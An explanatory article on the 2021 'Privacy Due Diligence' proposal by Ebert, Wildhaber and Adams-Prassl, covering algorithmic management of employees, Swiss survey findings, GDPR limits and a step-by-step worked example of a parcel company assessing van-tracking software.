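# Privacy Due Diligence: Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl on human rights and employee data

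## What is the article about, and where did it come from?

Privacy Due Diligence is a procedure in which an employer examines how its use of data about employees may harm them, then acts on what it finds. Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl (2021) proposed it in *Big Data in the workplace* to complement existing legal and technical protections, which they think have both potential and shortcomings. They argue that companies have a responsibility to respect privacy, and that an approach based on human rights has advantages for meeting that responsibility and for strengthening "human agency", people's capacity to decide and act for themselves. This account is based on the article's abstract and later papers that report its content.

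The article appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society* in May 2021. Isabel Ebert, the first author, works on business and human rights, the study of what companies owe the people their business affects. *Business and Human Rights in the Data Economy*, which she wrote with Busch and Wettstein, addresses the same question for all companies that deal in data, not only employers. Isabelle Wildhaber is a professor of law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and had already written about algorithmic discrimination at work. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, is best known for *Humans as a Service* (2018), a book on the rights of people who work through apps such as Uber. Ebert and Wildhaber also wrote a companion chapter, *Privacy in the Workplace* (2021), in which they stress how little bargaining power employees have when they want to challenge a monitoring tool.

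### People analytics and algorithmic management

People analytics is the collection and analysis of employee data to inform or make personnel decisions. Employers have long collected some of this data, such as appraisals, sick days and salaries. In *Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz*, a legal opinion for a Swiss trade union, Wildhaber and Ebert (2023) explain that employers now combine it with newer kinds, such as social media activity, sensor readings and GPS traces. An employer might use the results to screen job applicants, guess who is about to resign, or look for signs of insider trading.

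Employers have long monitored their staff, but the lawyer Gabriel Kasper identifies three new developments in *People analytics in private-law employment relationships*, the Council of Europe's summary of his doctoral thesis at St. Gallen. Phones and wearable sensors can collect data wherever the employee goes. Systems that were once separate can exchange data, so an employer can combine two sets of records and learn something that neither showed by itself. Software can also analyse the combined data in real time and make predictions from it. The second development is probably the hardest for employees to guard against, because someone who knows about each system may still not know what the employer can infer from both.

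Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work, whether or not a human manager makes the decisions. It overlaps with people analytics, but the emphasis is on running the work. Wildhaber and Ebert describe delivery drivers whose employers timed each stop. Drivers reported that managers asked what they had been doing for eight minutes, when the next house was 30 metres away and the walk should have taken 30 seconds. The timings did not account for weather or traffic. Some companies punished drivers for going too slowly, or for using low gears, on snowy, icy roads.

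A person imposed those penalties, which is why the definition does not require full automation. Wildhaber and Ebert found that people in the companies they studied only occasionally overruled a system's suggestions. A tool that makes recommendations can therefore affect an employee in much the same way as one that makes decisions.

### The project behind the article

The article grew out of "Big Data or Big Brother", a research project at the University of St. Gallen from 2017 to 2020. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded it as part of a national programme on big data. Antoinette Weibel, who studies trust and control in organisations, led a team that included Ebert, Wildhaber and Kasper, but not Adams-Prassl. Two institutes ran the project together, one for research on work and employment and one for business ethics.

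According to the University of St. Gallen's *Completed research projects*, the team wanted to know which big data methods Swiss companies were using on their staff, whether those methods built or damaged trust in the employer, and what could be improved from the standpoints of management, ethics and law. The project started from the concern that close control might make employees distrust their employer, and that the company might then lose whatever it hoped to gain from the data. The team expected the effect on trust to depend on the tools a company used, whether it had ethical guidelines about what to measure and why, and how it carried out its legal duties, so legal compliance was part of this management study from the beginning.

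The researchers worked in four phases. They first set up a network of practitioners and experts, then surveyed companies, studied a few of them in depth, and finally built a model from the data and discussed it with practitioners.

The plan for the second phase of the University of St. Gallen's *Big Data or Big Brother* project was to survey 1,200 Swiss companies, but 158 took part in the 2018 online survey. These figures don't give a response rate because it is not clear how many companies received an invitation.

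The survey asked respondents, mainly people responsible for human resources, whether their company used certain software tools for managing staff. Of the 158 companies, 64.6% (about 102) used at least one, which is the source of the "65% of companies" in Kasper's summary. Schafheitle, Weibel and Rickert (2022), in *Exploring the Chemistry of Datafication Control*, put the sample at 159. They report that nearly 95% of the companies had at least 250 employees, and that 22% were in finance and insurance, 19% in manufacturing and 12% in public administration.

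They also call it a convenience sample, meaning that they took the companies they could get rather than a random selection. Kasper's phrase about 65% of companies "in Switzerland" is therefore too broad. The figure describes mostly large employers that were willing to answer questions about monitoring. It includes very few small firms, which may have less use for such tools.

The team repeated the survey in 2020. The table sets the figures that Wildhaber and Ebert report for that year beside those for the first round, which come from a news report, Swissinfo's *Your employer might be watching you. Should you care?*

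| What companies used the tools for | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping and developing staff | 61% | 63% |
| Managing performance | 37% | 47% |
| Hiring | 21% | 39% |
| Designing work and workplaces | 38% | 36% |
| Compliance with rules | 18% | 22% |

Hiring tools spread fastest. By 2020, 39% of the companies used partly automatic tools to make a first selection among applicants. Much of the top line of the table consists of simple online staff surveys, so it is less dramatic than it looks. Performance tools could be more intrusive. Wildhaber and Ebert call software that tracks keystrokes and internet use widespread, and a few companies had begun to analyse how employees spent their time. These findings date from 2018 to 2020 and come from a sample so small that a handful of companies could noticeably change a percentage.

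One result from 2018 bears directly on the article's proposal. The researchers asked which outsiders helped design and use the tools. Consultancies did at about 60% of the companies, peers from other firms at 51%, trade unions at 10.5%, and civil society groups at none. Companies that took outside advice therefore seldom got it from anyone who spoke for the employees. (These percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of companies out of 158, so probably only some of the sample answered.)

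For the case studies, the team interviewed more than 100 managers and employees at five large Swiss companies between 2018 and 2020. Some companies only posted a description of the system on the intranet, and many of their employees did not know what the software measured or which decisions depended on it. Others ran pilot projects in which selected employees, known as "power users", explained the technology to colleagues and collected their complaints. Often nobody could tell whether the complaints changed the final system.

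Interviewees also disagreed about who was responsible for a decision. Employees thought it was obviously the boss, while managers mostly blamed the technology. Where employees did not accept a system, they found ways to trick it, which made the measurements worse.

The project's original subject was trust. Schafheitle, Weibel and Rickert reanalysed the survey to find which combinations of practices went together with high trust. They concluded that neither extensive data collection nor automation harms trust in itself, as long as the company takes the employees' view into account. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reform people analytics rather than abolish it, but the evidence on trust is thin because the ratings came from senior managers judging their own companies. The programme's closing report, the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Big Data*, draws on the whole project and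 is more cautious. It found that companies varied widely in how open they were and how much say they gave employees, and that trust varied with both.

### How common the tools are now

Newer figures are higher, though they measure something else. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The survey did not cover Switzerland.

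The OECD attributes the high totals partly to its broad definition, which includes software that draws up shift schedules and the collection of data on workers without any processing. The breakdown is more informative. In the four European countries, 67% of managers reported monitoring tools but only 35% reported tools that evaluate performance, while in the United States both figures were around 90%. Among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. This was the most common complaint in the survey, and the St. Gallen team had found the same confusion in its interviews.

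HR analytics can be widely used without being sophisticated. In *HR analytics between ambition and reality*, Gerber, Krause and colleagues (2024) surveyed 133 companies in Switzerland and found that most still used it to describe the past rather than to make predictions.

### Human rights due diligence

Ebert told Swissinfo during the project that, with so many legal grey areas, where an employer draws the line increasingly depends on ethics and on what employees and the public will accept. In the article, Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl look for a firmer basis in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted these 31 principles for the United Nations, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, states protect human rights, companies respect them, and victims have access to remedy.

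The second part of the Guiding Principles matters most here. It gives every company, whatever its size, a responsibility to respect human rights that goes beyond obeying national law, so an employer cannot meet it just by showing that a monitoring tool is legal. These rights include privacy, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary interference with it. The main weakness of the Guiding Principles is that they are not binding, and no court can fine a company for ignoring them, although a 2024 European Union directive turned part of their content into law for very large companies.

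To meet the responsibility, a company carries out human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which it assesses the harm it does or might do to people's rights, acts on the findings to prevent or mitigate that harm, checks whether its measures work, and reports on them. The people whose rights are at stake, called rights-holders, are mainly employees here, and sometimes their families, for instance when a work phone records what happens at home. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should consult rights-holders meaningfully while assessing the harm. Privacy Due Diligence is the authors' four-step version of this process for employee privacy.

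The name is easy to misunderstand, because "due diligence" usually means the checks a buyer makes before taking over a company. Suppose somebody wants to buy a delivery firm with a system like the one that timed the drivers. The buyer's lawyers go through the firm's debts, contracts and pending lawsuits. They will care about the tracking system if a regulator might fine the firm for it or if a strike looks likely, because either would make the firm worth less. If the system is legal, saves fuel and has provoked no complaints, they have no reason to mention it.

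Human rights due diligence starts with the risk to the driver. An inaccurate timing that leads to an undeserved warning is a harm, even if the driver never complains and the firm loses no money. The two inquiries can overlap, since people who suffer harm sometimes sue. The Guiding Principles allow a company to handle both in one risk-management system, provided that it covers risks to rights-holders as well as to the company. However, a buyer ranks problems by what they may cost it. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with everything at once begins with the harm that is most severe for the people affected, or that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. The buyer's inquiry also ends when the deal closes, whereas the employer has to repeat its own as the software and its uses of the data change.

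## Why would data protection law and technical safeguards not be enough?

Employers in the European Union must already follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and they can buy software with privacy settings built in. Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl want to add to these protections because they see a risk to employees at every stage of handling their data. Bilić (2025), in *Mitigating Digital Panopticism in the Workplace by Integrating Human Rights Due Diligence*, reports that they divide this process into collection, analysis, use and erasure. Nowik (2024), in *Big Data Analytics in the Algorithmic Management Process*, makes the same point about transport platforms such as Uber.

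The risk changes from stage to stage. *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) includes workplace examples for all four stages. It comes from the Article 29 Working Party, where the EU's data protection authorities met until 2018.

- **Collection.** Employees may not know what the employer records. Some software for remote workers logs keystrokes and mouse movements, takes screenshots and switches on the webcam.
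- **Analysis.** The employer knows far more than the employee about what the data can reveal, and a mistake can count against one person or a whole group. Video software can look for factory workers who depart from a set pattern of movement, but someone may move differently because of a bad back.
- **Use.** Employees have little say over what happens to the data next. A company might record who enters its server room so that it can investigate a theft, then use the same times to judge performance.
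- **Erasure.** Employees often can't tell whether the employer has deleted anything. An employer should generally delete an unsuccessful applicant's data once it is clear that there will be no job, but the applicant would have to ask, and then trust the answer.

The Working Party discusses these cases to explain what the law allows, and it regards most of the intrusive uses as unlawful. The four stages are therefore a good guide to where employees can be harmed, but they don't establish that the law leaves employees unprotected, which depends on how well each existing tool works.

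### Consent

Someone who dislikes an app's privacy terms can usually do without the app, but an employee who dislikes a monitoring system would have to refuse the person who pays their salary. The Working Party concludes that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". An employee who fears that a refusal will count against them is under pressure even if the employer makes no threat. Silence isn't consent either, so an employer can't treat unchanged default settings as agreement.

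The Working Party wrote mainly about the directive that preceded the GDPR. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took the same position under the GDPR itself in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), but it allows exceptions. For example, if a film crew comes to an office, the employer can ask the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background, provided that anyone who does gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. They can consent freely because refusing does them no harm. That is rarely true of monitoring. If most of a team agrees to keystroke logging, the people who decline will stand out.

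Employers therefore usually need another legal basis, commonly "legitimate interest". The employer must have a legitimate purpose, the monitoring must be necessary and proportionate to it, and the method must be the least intrusive available. Employees can object, but the employer first judges whether the monitoring meets these conditions, and it has a stake in the result. This conflict of interest is probably a better reason for an additional procedure than the weakness of consent, which the law already recognises.

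### What the GDPR gives employees

Article 22 is one of the three GDPR articles that matter most here. It protects people from decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a dismissal would. Nowik lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the employer relies on contract or consent, it must still let the employee give their side, challenge the decision and have a human review it.

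The word "solely" limits Article 22 of the GDPR to fully automated decisions. If software recommends a warning and a manager signs it, the employer can say that the manager decided, even if its managers hardly ever disagree with the software. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. An employee would still have to find out how heavily the manager relied on the software's recommendation.

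Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The employer has to examine the risks and find ways to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing, under Article 36. This process comes closer to human rights due diligence than anything else in the GDPR.

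However, the employer carries out the assessment itself and must seek the views of employees or their representatives only "where appropriate". In sensible but non-binding advice, the Working Party recommends that employers always involve a representative sample of employees in judging whether monitoring is necessary, because IT staff often write the monitoring policy and tend to think mainly about security.

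Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries make more specific rules for employment, through legislation or collective agreements. These rules must protect employees' dignity and rights, particularly regarding transparency, monitoring systems and data transfers within a corporate group. The article gives employees no direct rights, so the protection it offers depends on the rules adopted in each country.

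Even countries with their own rules on employee data can't be sure those rules are valid. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) describe two judgments, from 2023 and 2024, in which the Court of Justice held that national rules must add something distinct to the GDPR and include real safeguards. German rules fell short in both cases, which leaves doubt about similar rules elsewhere.

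### Different rules in different countries

Suppose a company wants to introduce the same monitoring software at all its European offices. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say over new technology and can bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. In Spain and Italy, the company must tell workers' representatives how an algorithmic management system works and what effect it has. In Ireland, Gaudio and Nogarede found no significant role for workers' representatives.

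Even where strong rules exist, they don't protect everyone. Only about 45% of German workers have a works council. In France, the telecoms company Orange did not consult its works council about a tool it has been working on that records and analyses conversations in real time.

Regulators and courts can also reach different conclusions about the same employer. The French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million over its system for managing performance in warehouses. The authority in the German state of Lower Saxony also took action against Amazon, but a court overturned that action.

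The differences are larger outside Europe. Hendrickx (2022), in *Protection of workers' personal data*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization, notes that countries accept privacy as a human right but interpret it according to their own history, culture and politics. Bilić adds that national labour and data protection law usually determines an employer's liability, while a multinational may monitor staff across many borders. Such a company could obey the law everywhere and still treat its staff in one country much worse than in another. A human rights standard has an advantage here because the company's responsibility does not depend on where the employee works.

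### Privacy by design

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system's technology and default settings from the start. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed the idea, and Article 25 of the GDPR requires a version of it. Bilić says that Ebert and her co-authors present it as a way to supplement the law and protect privacy across borders. The objections below are Bilić's unless another source is cited.

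Good design can prevent some problems. For example, an employer may want to be able to find lost work phones. The Working Party suggests a system that records each phone's location but shows it to the employer only if someone reports the phone missing, so nobody has to trust a manager not to look.

Proportionality, the principle that a measure should intrude on people no more than its purpose justifies, is harder to build into software. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on circumstances that the designer can't know in advance. A programmer can set a company car to record its location outside working hours only if it leaves a certain region, which guards against theft without following the driver home. The software can apply this rule because someone has already weighed theft against privacy. It is much harder to write a rule for when a manager may look at a driver's route after a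 customer complains. The decision might depend on how serious the complaint is, whether the driver disputes it, and whether the manager could simply have asked the driver.

Bilić also argues that the balance may change as more intrusive technology appears. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar observation in *Köpke v Germany* (2010), a case about an employee who lost her job after covert video surveillance. Programmers also have to turn legal terms into code when lawyers don't agree on what the terms mean. Smaller employers may struggle with the cost, and a system that was adequate when new may become outdated if nobody updates it.

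Removing names does not fully protect employees either. The Working Party also judged it unlawful for employers to give staff wearable health trackers even when an outside company sends the employer only combined results. It warned that even among more than a thousand employees, an employer with other information about them could pick out individuals with high blood pressure or obesity.

These are good arguments against relying on technology alone, but few people propose that, and Article 25 covers organisational measures as well as technical ones. One of Bilić's success stories is Microsoft's Productivity Score, which originally let employers see figures for individual employees. Microsoft removed those figures in 2020, which was a real improvement, but it did so only after outsiders had criticised the product. Design can fix a problem once someone has noticed it, so a company also needs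 a way to hear from the people affected before it switches the system on.

### Combined tools and unequal risks

Ebert and Wildhaber identify two further problems in *Privacy in the Workplace*. The first arises when employers combine data from different monitoring tools, which Kasper also described. Leicht-Deobald, Busch, Wildhaber and colleagues (2019) explain how this happens in *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*. Firms such as Oracle, IBM and SAP sell software that gathers records from several databases into a single profile of each employee, and companies increasingly link this software to their customer, logistics and finance systems.

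An employer might have door records, a shared calendar and location data from work phones. The door records show that an employee leaves early every second Thursday, the calendar has that time marked as private, and the employee's phone is near a fertility clinic. Together, these records could suggest fertility treatment, but an assessment of any one system might find little to worry about. The GDPR doesn't prevent the employer from assessing all three together, so this isn't strictly a gap in the law. But a company buying a new calendar will naturally assess the calendar, and may not consider what it could reveal when combined with the door records and phone locations.

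The second problem is that workplace monitoring creates greater risks for women, people of colour and marginalised groups. Bilić mentions employers that use data to infer whether someone plans to start a family. If an employer acts on such a guess, women will probably suffer most, whether or not the guess is right. A system can therefore look acceptable for the workforce as a whole and still seriously harm some workers. An employer has to examine the effects on each group separately to find such harm, and it is more likely to do so if members of those groups take part in the assessment.

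### Is enforcement the real gap?

A defender of the GDPR could accept much of this and still see no need for another procedure, because the regulation already requires employers to assess high risks, justify their monitoring and be able to demonstrate that they comply. On this view, the authorities should enforce those duties when employers don't meet them. Gaudio and Nogarede report that the European Commission is likewise concentrating on better enforcement of existing law, though it has not ruled out a new law on algorithmic management.

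One of the article's own examples supports this reply. As Nowik reports it, a system that tracks a delivery van to tell customers when to expect a parcel may seem harmless, but becomes more troubling if the employer uses the van's movements to dictate when the driver can eat or go to the toilet. The Working Party had already said that employers must not use vehicle data to track and evaluate staff, so this second use is probably already illegal in the EU.

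Gaudio and Nogarede provide the best evidence on how much enforcement there is. They drew on reports by legal experts in ten EU countries, who reviewed the work of data protection authorities up to the end of 2024 and, in most countries, court cases up to September 2025. Workplace enforcement was weak and uneven, and Italy was the only clear exception. Most cases concerned older technology such as cameras, email and GPS. Outside platform work, hardly any concerned Article 22 or algorithmic management. An Austrian chamber that represents employees co-commissioned the study and was likely to be receptive to critical findings, but the pattern was much the same in most of the ten countries.

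Bavaria received fewer than five complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024. Managers' answers to an OECD survey make it hard to believe that this is because employers behave well. In EU firms, 69% of the managers surveyed said that their algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data. Gaudio and Nogarede consider this very unlikely, because the GDPR defines personal data so broadly. A manager who wrongly believes this has no reason to carry out an impact assessment.

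Even when employees complain, the authorities may not have the staff to investigate. The expert on Austria described an authority that gives complainants short deadlines to respond and drops cases when the employer belatedly complies.

The study therefore supports the defender on the central fact that nobody can say how well the GDPR would protect employees if authorities enforced it properly. But Gaudio and Nogarede think more than enforcement is missing. The GDPR gives its rights to individuals, who seldom have the knowledge or money to use them against an employer. Article 80 allows certain non-profit organisations to complain on people's behalf, but few countries let them do so without an individual's mandate, and Italy excludes workers' representatives altogether. Where national labour law gives unions rights of their own, as in Italy and Spain, they have gone to court over algorithmic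 management and won. That suggests the GDPR has a design fault that larger budgets for the authorities would not correct.

The GDPR right to obtain a copy of one's data has worked well for employees. Workers use it to gather evidence for other disputes, and it helped a platform worker in Palermo win recognition as an employee in 2020. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would let employers refuse or charge for a request if the person "exploits" the right for purposes other than data protection. The member states agreed their own position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want the negotiations that follow to preserve the GDPR's current definition of personal data.

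The evidence on enforcement also poses a problem for Privacy Due Diligence. An employer that neglects a legal duty to assess risks, even when it could be fined, is unlikely to volunteer for a more demanding assessment. The procedure is more useful to an employer that wants to comply but has to judge for itself how much monitoring its interests justify, often in a country where it can do so without consulting its employees.

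## How does Privacy Due Diligence work, step by step?

The employer starts by mapping how its use of data affects people's privacy. It then looks for harms that its existing safeguards miss, deals with the worst of them, and makes the process a permanent part of running the business. Nowik reports these four steps, with page references to the article, and applies them to transport platforms. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should carry out due diligence, but the Principles include no template for privacy at work, so Ebert and colleagues designed one.

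The delivery van is a useful test of the procedure because its location could be used to serve customers or to dictate the driver's breaks. That contrast comes from the article, as Nowik reports it, but the other details below are hypothetical. Suppose a parcel company wants to buy tracking software so that customers get a message when the van is ten minutes away.

### Who is responsible?

The parcel company is responsible for the tool, even though another firm wrote the software. Wildhaber and Ebert (2021), in *Piercing the Veil of Opacity*, argue that an employer operating people analytics tools should keep primary responsibility for them, under strong human oversight, and carry out the due diligence. A manager who disciplined a driver for stopping too long could not then blame a technical cause, an excuse the St. Gallen team heard in its interviews.

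This seems right, because the employer decides what to do with the data. The vendor may not know that a customer uses its product to police toilet breaks. However, employers buy most of these systems from outside suppliers. In their 2023 legal opinion, Wildhaber and Ebert note that the buyer often doesn't know exactly what an off-the-shelf product measures or where it is inaccurate, because the manufacturer doesn't fully disclose this. The parcel company should therefore ask the vendor its questions before signing the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. The vendor also keeps some responsibility, as the word "primarily" implies, and the Guiding Principles apply to it as they do to any other company.

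### Mapping the privacy footprint

The company begins by consulting the people the system might harm. Nowik includes employees' partners and children as well as employees. The company starts from the position of these rights-holders and asks what the system could do to them, whereas in ordinary consultation employers usually start from their own plan and ask what people think of it.

At the parcel company, this means talking to permanent staff, agency drivers, and the families of drivers who park their vans at home overnight. Some drivers may not object because they think the software only tracks traffic. In Wildhaber and Ebert's case studies, employees who didn't understand the data processing couldn't take an informed part in consultations.

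The article proposes a privacy impact assessment that involves people from inside and outside the company. It resembles the assessment that the GDPR requires, but puts more weight on participation. A union's data specialist, for example, might point out that a record of every stop a driver makes could reveal that the driver has a bowel disease or prays at midday. The assessment should identify which groups the system would affect most and why they are vulnerable.

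By the end, the parcel company should know what data the software records, who can see it, how long it is kept and whom it could hurt. It might discover that the software has a screen that shows dispatchers the length of every stop. The company didn't ask for this feature, so nobody there has considered whether drivers should be subject to it.

Wildhaber and Ebert want employers to consult before deciding to introduce a system. They also recommend repeating the assessment every year and whenever the employer adds another tool, because the effects of several tools can build up.

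The company can easily consult employees who don't represent the whole workforce. Many employers test new systems on volunteers, but Wildhaber and Ebert warn that a pilot project can't reflect how much working days vary across a whole workforce. The driver with a bowel disease is unlikely to volunteer, and may not want to explain the problem to a manager. An assessment that requires employees to disclose their illnesses would also invade their privacy. Drivers could more safely speak to a union or an outside doctor, who could tell the company, without naming anyone, that some drivers need frequent stops.

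### Finding the gaps

The company next compares the risks on its map with its existing safeguards. Wildhaber and Ebert suggest first describing and evaluating each safeguard, then marking the risks that none of them covers, and then looking for new measures.

According to Nowik, the gap analysis in the article has two parts. The company first checks the legal requirements, including proportionality and consent, and decides how to interpret unclear legal terms. It then considers ethical grey areas, where the law gives no clear answer and a manager or employee may face a dilemma. People inside the company make most of these decisions, but they should involve the wider group that took part in the mapping.

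For the van, the legal part is fairly easy in the EU. The company can probably justify using the location to notify customers, as long as it doesn't keep the data longer than it needs. It can't use the dispatchers' screen to evaluate drivers if it follows the data protection authorities' advice on vehicle tracking. A company that only wanted to comply with the law might switch off the screen and do nothing more.

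But suppose the company also removes the drivers' names from old journey times and uses the fastest journeys to plan future routes. Every driver still has a right to a break, but the schedule leaves no time for one, so anyone who stops for lunch finishes late. The company would be controlling breaks with location data after all, even though no dispatcher looks at any individual's movements. The ethical part of the analysis is meant to find this kind of harm.

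Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl also expect the gap analysis to help a company write a privacy policy that works across jurisdictions. The parcel company could bar its dispatchers everywhere from judging drivers by their location, even in countries where the law allows it. This would benefit drivers in those countries, but the company would have to give up a practice that is legal there.

The ethical part is also the easiest to do badly. A court can check whether a company broke the law, but two well-meaning companies could disagree about whether the same route planner is acceptable. If lawyers do the whole analysis, they may assume that anything legal is acceptable. The company should at least write down why it accepted a risk, so that drivers can challenge the reasoning later.

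### Ranking the risks and reducing them

Following the Guiding Principles, the employer now ranks the risks by severity and decides what to do about the worst. Nowik reports that the company may conclude data-driven monitoring isn't the best way to balance productivity and privacy. The procedure can therefore end with a decision not to monitor, but the employer makes that decision.

The parcel company might rank its risks like this:

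| Risk | Why it ranks there | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers avoid drinking or delay going to the toilet | It can damage their health | Put breaks into the route schedule |
| Records of stops reveal illness or religion | Nobody can make a manager forget what they have learned | Switch off the dispatchers' screen and delete locations after delivery |
| Customers get an inaccurate arrival time | It is a minor nuisance | Improve the estimate later |

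Severity matters more here than the number of people affected. If only one driver in two hundred has a bowel disease, a ranking based on complaints might put the problem last, especially if that driver is too embarrassed to complain.

The company could also do without location tracking. Its drivers already scan each parcel on delivery, and the scan could trigger a message to the next customer. The message would be slightly less precise, but most customers would probably not mind. However, each scan records the time, so a manager could still monitor drivers by working out how long they took between two houses. The company would need to restrict access to those times too.

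Managers can also reduce harm by changing how they use the data. Some of the companies in Wildhaber and Ebert's case studies tried to create a culture in which people could learn from mistakes. Their managers and employees used the measurements mainly to start discussions in regular appraisals. Other companies, including those that punished drivers for going slowly on icy roads, treated the figures as beyond dispute. This is good evidence that the same kind of tool can do more or less harm depending on the manager. But that also makes good management a fragile safeguard, because a new manager can return to the old habits as long as the data is there.

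The employer's own interests are likely to distort this step most. A company could correctly identify missed breaks as its most serious problem and still put its effort into deleting old location records, because that costs almost nothing and looks good in a report, while adding half an hour to every route costs money every day.

### Anchoring privacy in the workplace

Nowik reports that, in the final step, the company should keep assessing its effects on privacy, reporting on them and learning from them. It should also check whether anyone is accountable for monitoring, and ask those affected whether the oversight works. People who may suffer harm should have direct access to a grievance channel, and the company needs ways to remedy harm as well as prevent it.

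The parcel company could give one senior manager the power to switch off any tracking feature, and could log who looks at location records. Drivers should be able to complain to someone other than their own supervisor. If a dispatcher punishes a driver for a toilet stop, the company should withdraw the warning, repay any lost bonus and find out how the dispatcher got the data. If it finds that a software update turned the dispatchers' screen back on, it has to go back to its map and check what else the update changed.

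In the St. Gallen case studies, employees mostly had only informal channels, such as the "power users" in pilot projects or their own managers. Wildhaber and Ebert suggest that people may find it easier to be honest through such channels. But a driver is unlikely to speak openly to a supervisor about a complaint against that supervisor.

In their 2023 opinion, they recommend that employers publish the impact assessment, except for confidential technical and commercial information. Employers should also disclose what they changed in response to employees' views. This disclosure is particularly useful because a company that reports ten meetings with drivers but no changes needs to explain why, and may have consulted them only as a formality.

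### How the versions differ

Ebert and Wildhaber describe the procedure in three ways. Their companion chapter, *Privacy in the Workplace*, lists four key features instead of four steps, and the legal opinion follows the order of the Guiding Principles more closely. The table matches the parts that seem to correspond.

| Privacy Due Diligence | *Privacy in the Workplace* | Wildhaber and Ebert, 2023 |
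|---|---|---|
| Map the privacy footprint | Human rights impact assessment; "techno-social" stakeholder engagement | Identify and assess the effects |
| Find the gaps | No separate feature | Prevent and reduce harm |
| Rank the risks and reduce them | No separate feature | Prevent and reduce harm |
| Anchor privacy in the workplace | Grievance and remedy; oversight and accountability | Track whether measures work; communicate |

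The content is similar, but the emphasis changes. "Techno-social" engagement probably means involving people in questions about the technology together with its effects on them, which fits the article's point that employees may not know what a system can reveal. The chapter also makes grievance and remedy a main feature, whereas the article includes them in its last step. An employer that follows the article could put most of its effort into assessment and leave complaints until the end. It would be better to open the grievance channel before switching the system on, since drivers may have complaints on the first day.

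The 2023 version is stronger on collective participation. Wildhaber and Ebert describe a possible duty for the employer to set up the process early with the employees' representatives or the responsible union, and they recommend making collective consultation compulsory. AlgorithmWatch CH's *How employees can influence the use of algorithms in their workplace*, an English summary of the opinion, adds that acting collectively matters because individuals who object alone may risk dismissal.

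### Why employees still need courts

Nowik reports that Privacy Due Diligence can only complement litigation. An employer investigating a complaint against itself can reject it or refuse to reveal how its software works, but a court can order the employer to reveal this. Wildhaber and Ebert describe an Amsterdam judgment of April 2023 in cases that London drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The court required the platforms to disclose which factors influenced their automated decisions, including how they allocated work, which the drivers could not have forced them to do in a consultation.

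Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl want due diligence to supplement litigation, which has its own weaknesses. AlgorithmWatch CH notes that it is often unclear which individuals monitoring has affected, and that one person may gain too little from a case to make it worthwhile. A driver who has lost a few lunch breaks probably won't sue. Due diligence could prevent the problem at much lower cost, as long as the company doesn't ask drivers to give up their right to go to court to use its complaints procedure.

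### Is consultation enough?

Nowik also reports the criticism that human rights methods fail to promote workers' collective voice. Privacy is usually understood as an individual right, so a company might interview many drivers separately and never deal with them as a group. The company would learn a lot about their concerns, but the drivers would gain no bargaining power. Wildhaber and Ebert observed this in their case studies, where companies used the systems across the workforce but collected feedback mainly from individuals and rarely consulted employees collectively.

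Ebert, Wildhaber and Adams-Prassl argue that employers should keep engaging with trade unions, works councils or other representatives, so that they hear both individual and collective views. They also point out that privacy supports other rights, including freedom of association, which makes it more than a private matter. For example, if a manager can see which drivers meet at the depot after work, the drivers may hesitate to organise.

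However, the employer can hear a union's views without needing its agreement. Nowik reports that the procedure can address the imbalance of bargaining power because it can go beyond the terms of the employment contract. It can cover subjects that the contract leaves out, but the employer still makes the final decision on them.

Wildhaber and Ebert argue that Swiss law gives employees a right to be consulted about any system that an employer could use to monitor them, because monitoring can affect their health. The employer must listen to their proposals, discuss them and give reasons if it rejects them, but it doesn't have to accept them. Employees have a stronger right of co-decision, which can amount to a veto, on matters such as Sunday work, but not on monitoring. Even the right to be consulted isn't working well, since there was no structured process in the case studies that included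 all three parts of consultation.

Other countries go further. In Germany, works councils have a mandatory right of co-determination over technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Austria also requires the works council's consent to technical systems for controlling employees. Bilić explains that employers in Croatia need the works council's prior consent for video surveillance that continuously records employees' movements at work.

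If the parcel company's drivers oppose the dispatchers' screen, a Swiss employer could discuss it with them, explain that it disagrees and switch the screen on. A German employer would first have to reach an agreement with its works council. Consultation without a veto therefore answers the criticism that workers aren't heard, but not that they lack power. Wildhaber and Ebert seem to recognise this, since their list of possible reforms to Swiss law includes a right of co-decision over these systems as well as mandatory due diligence.

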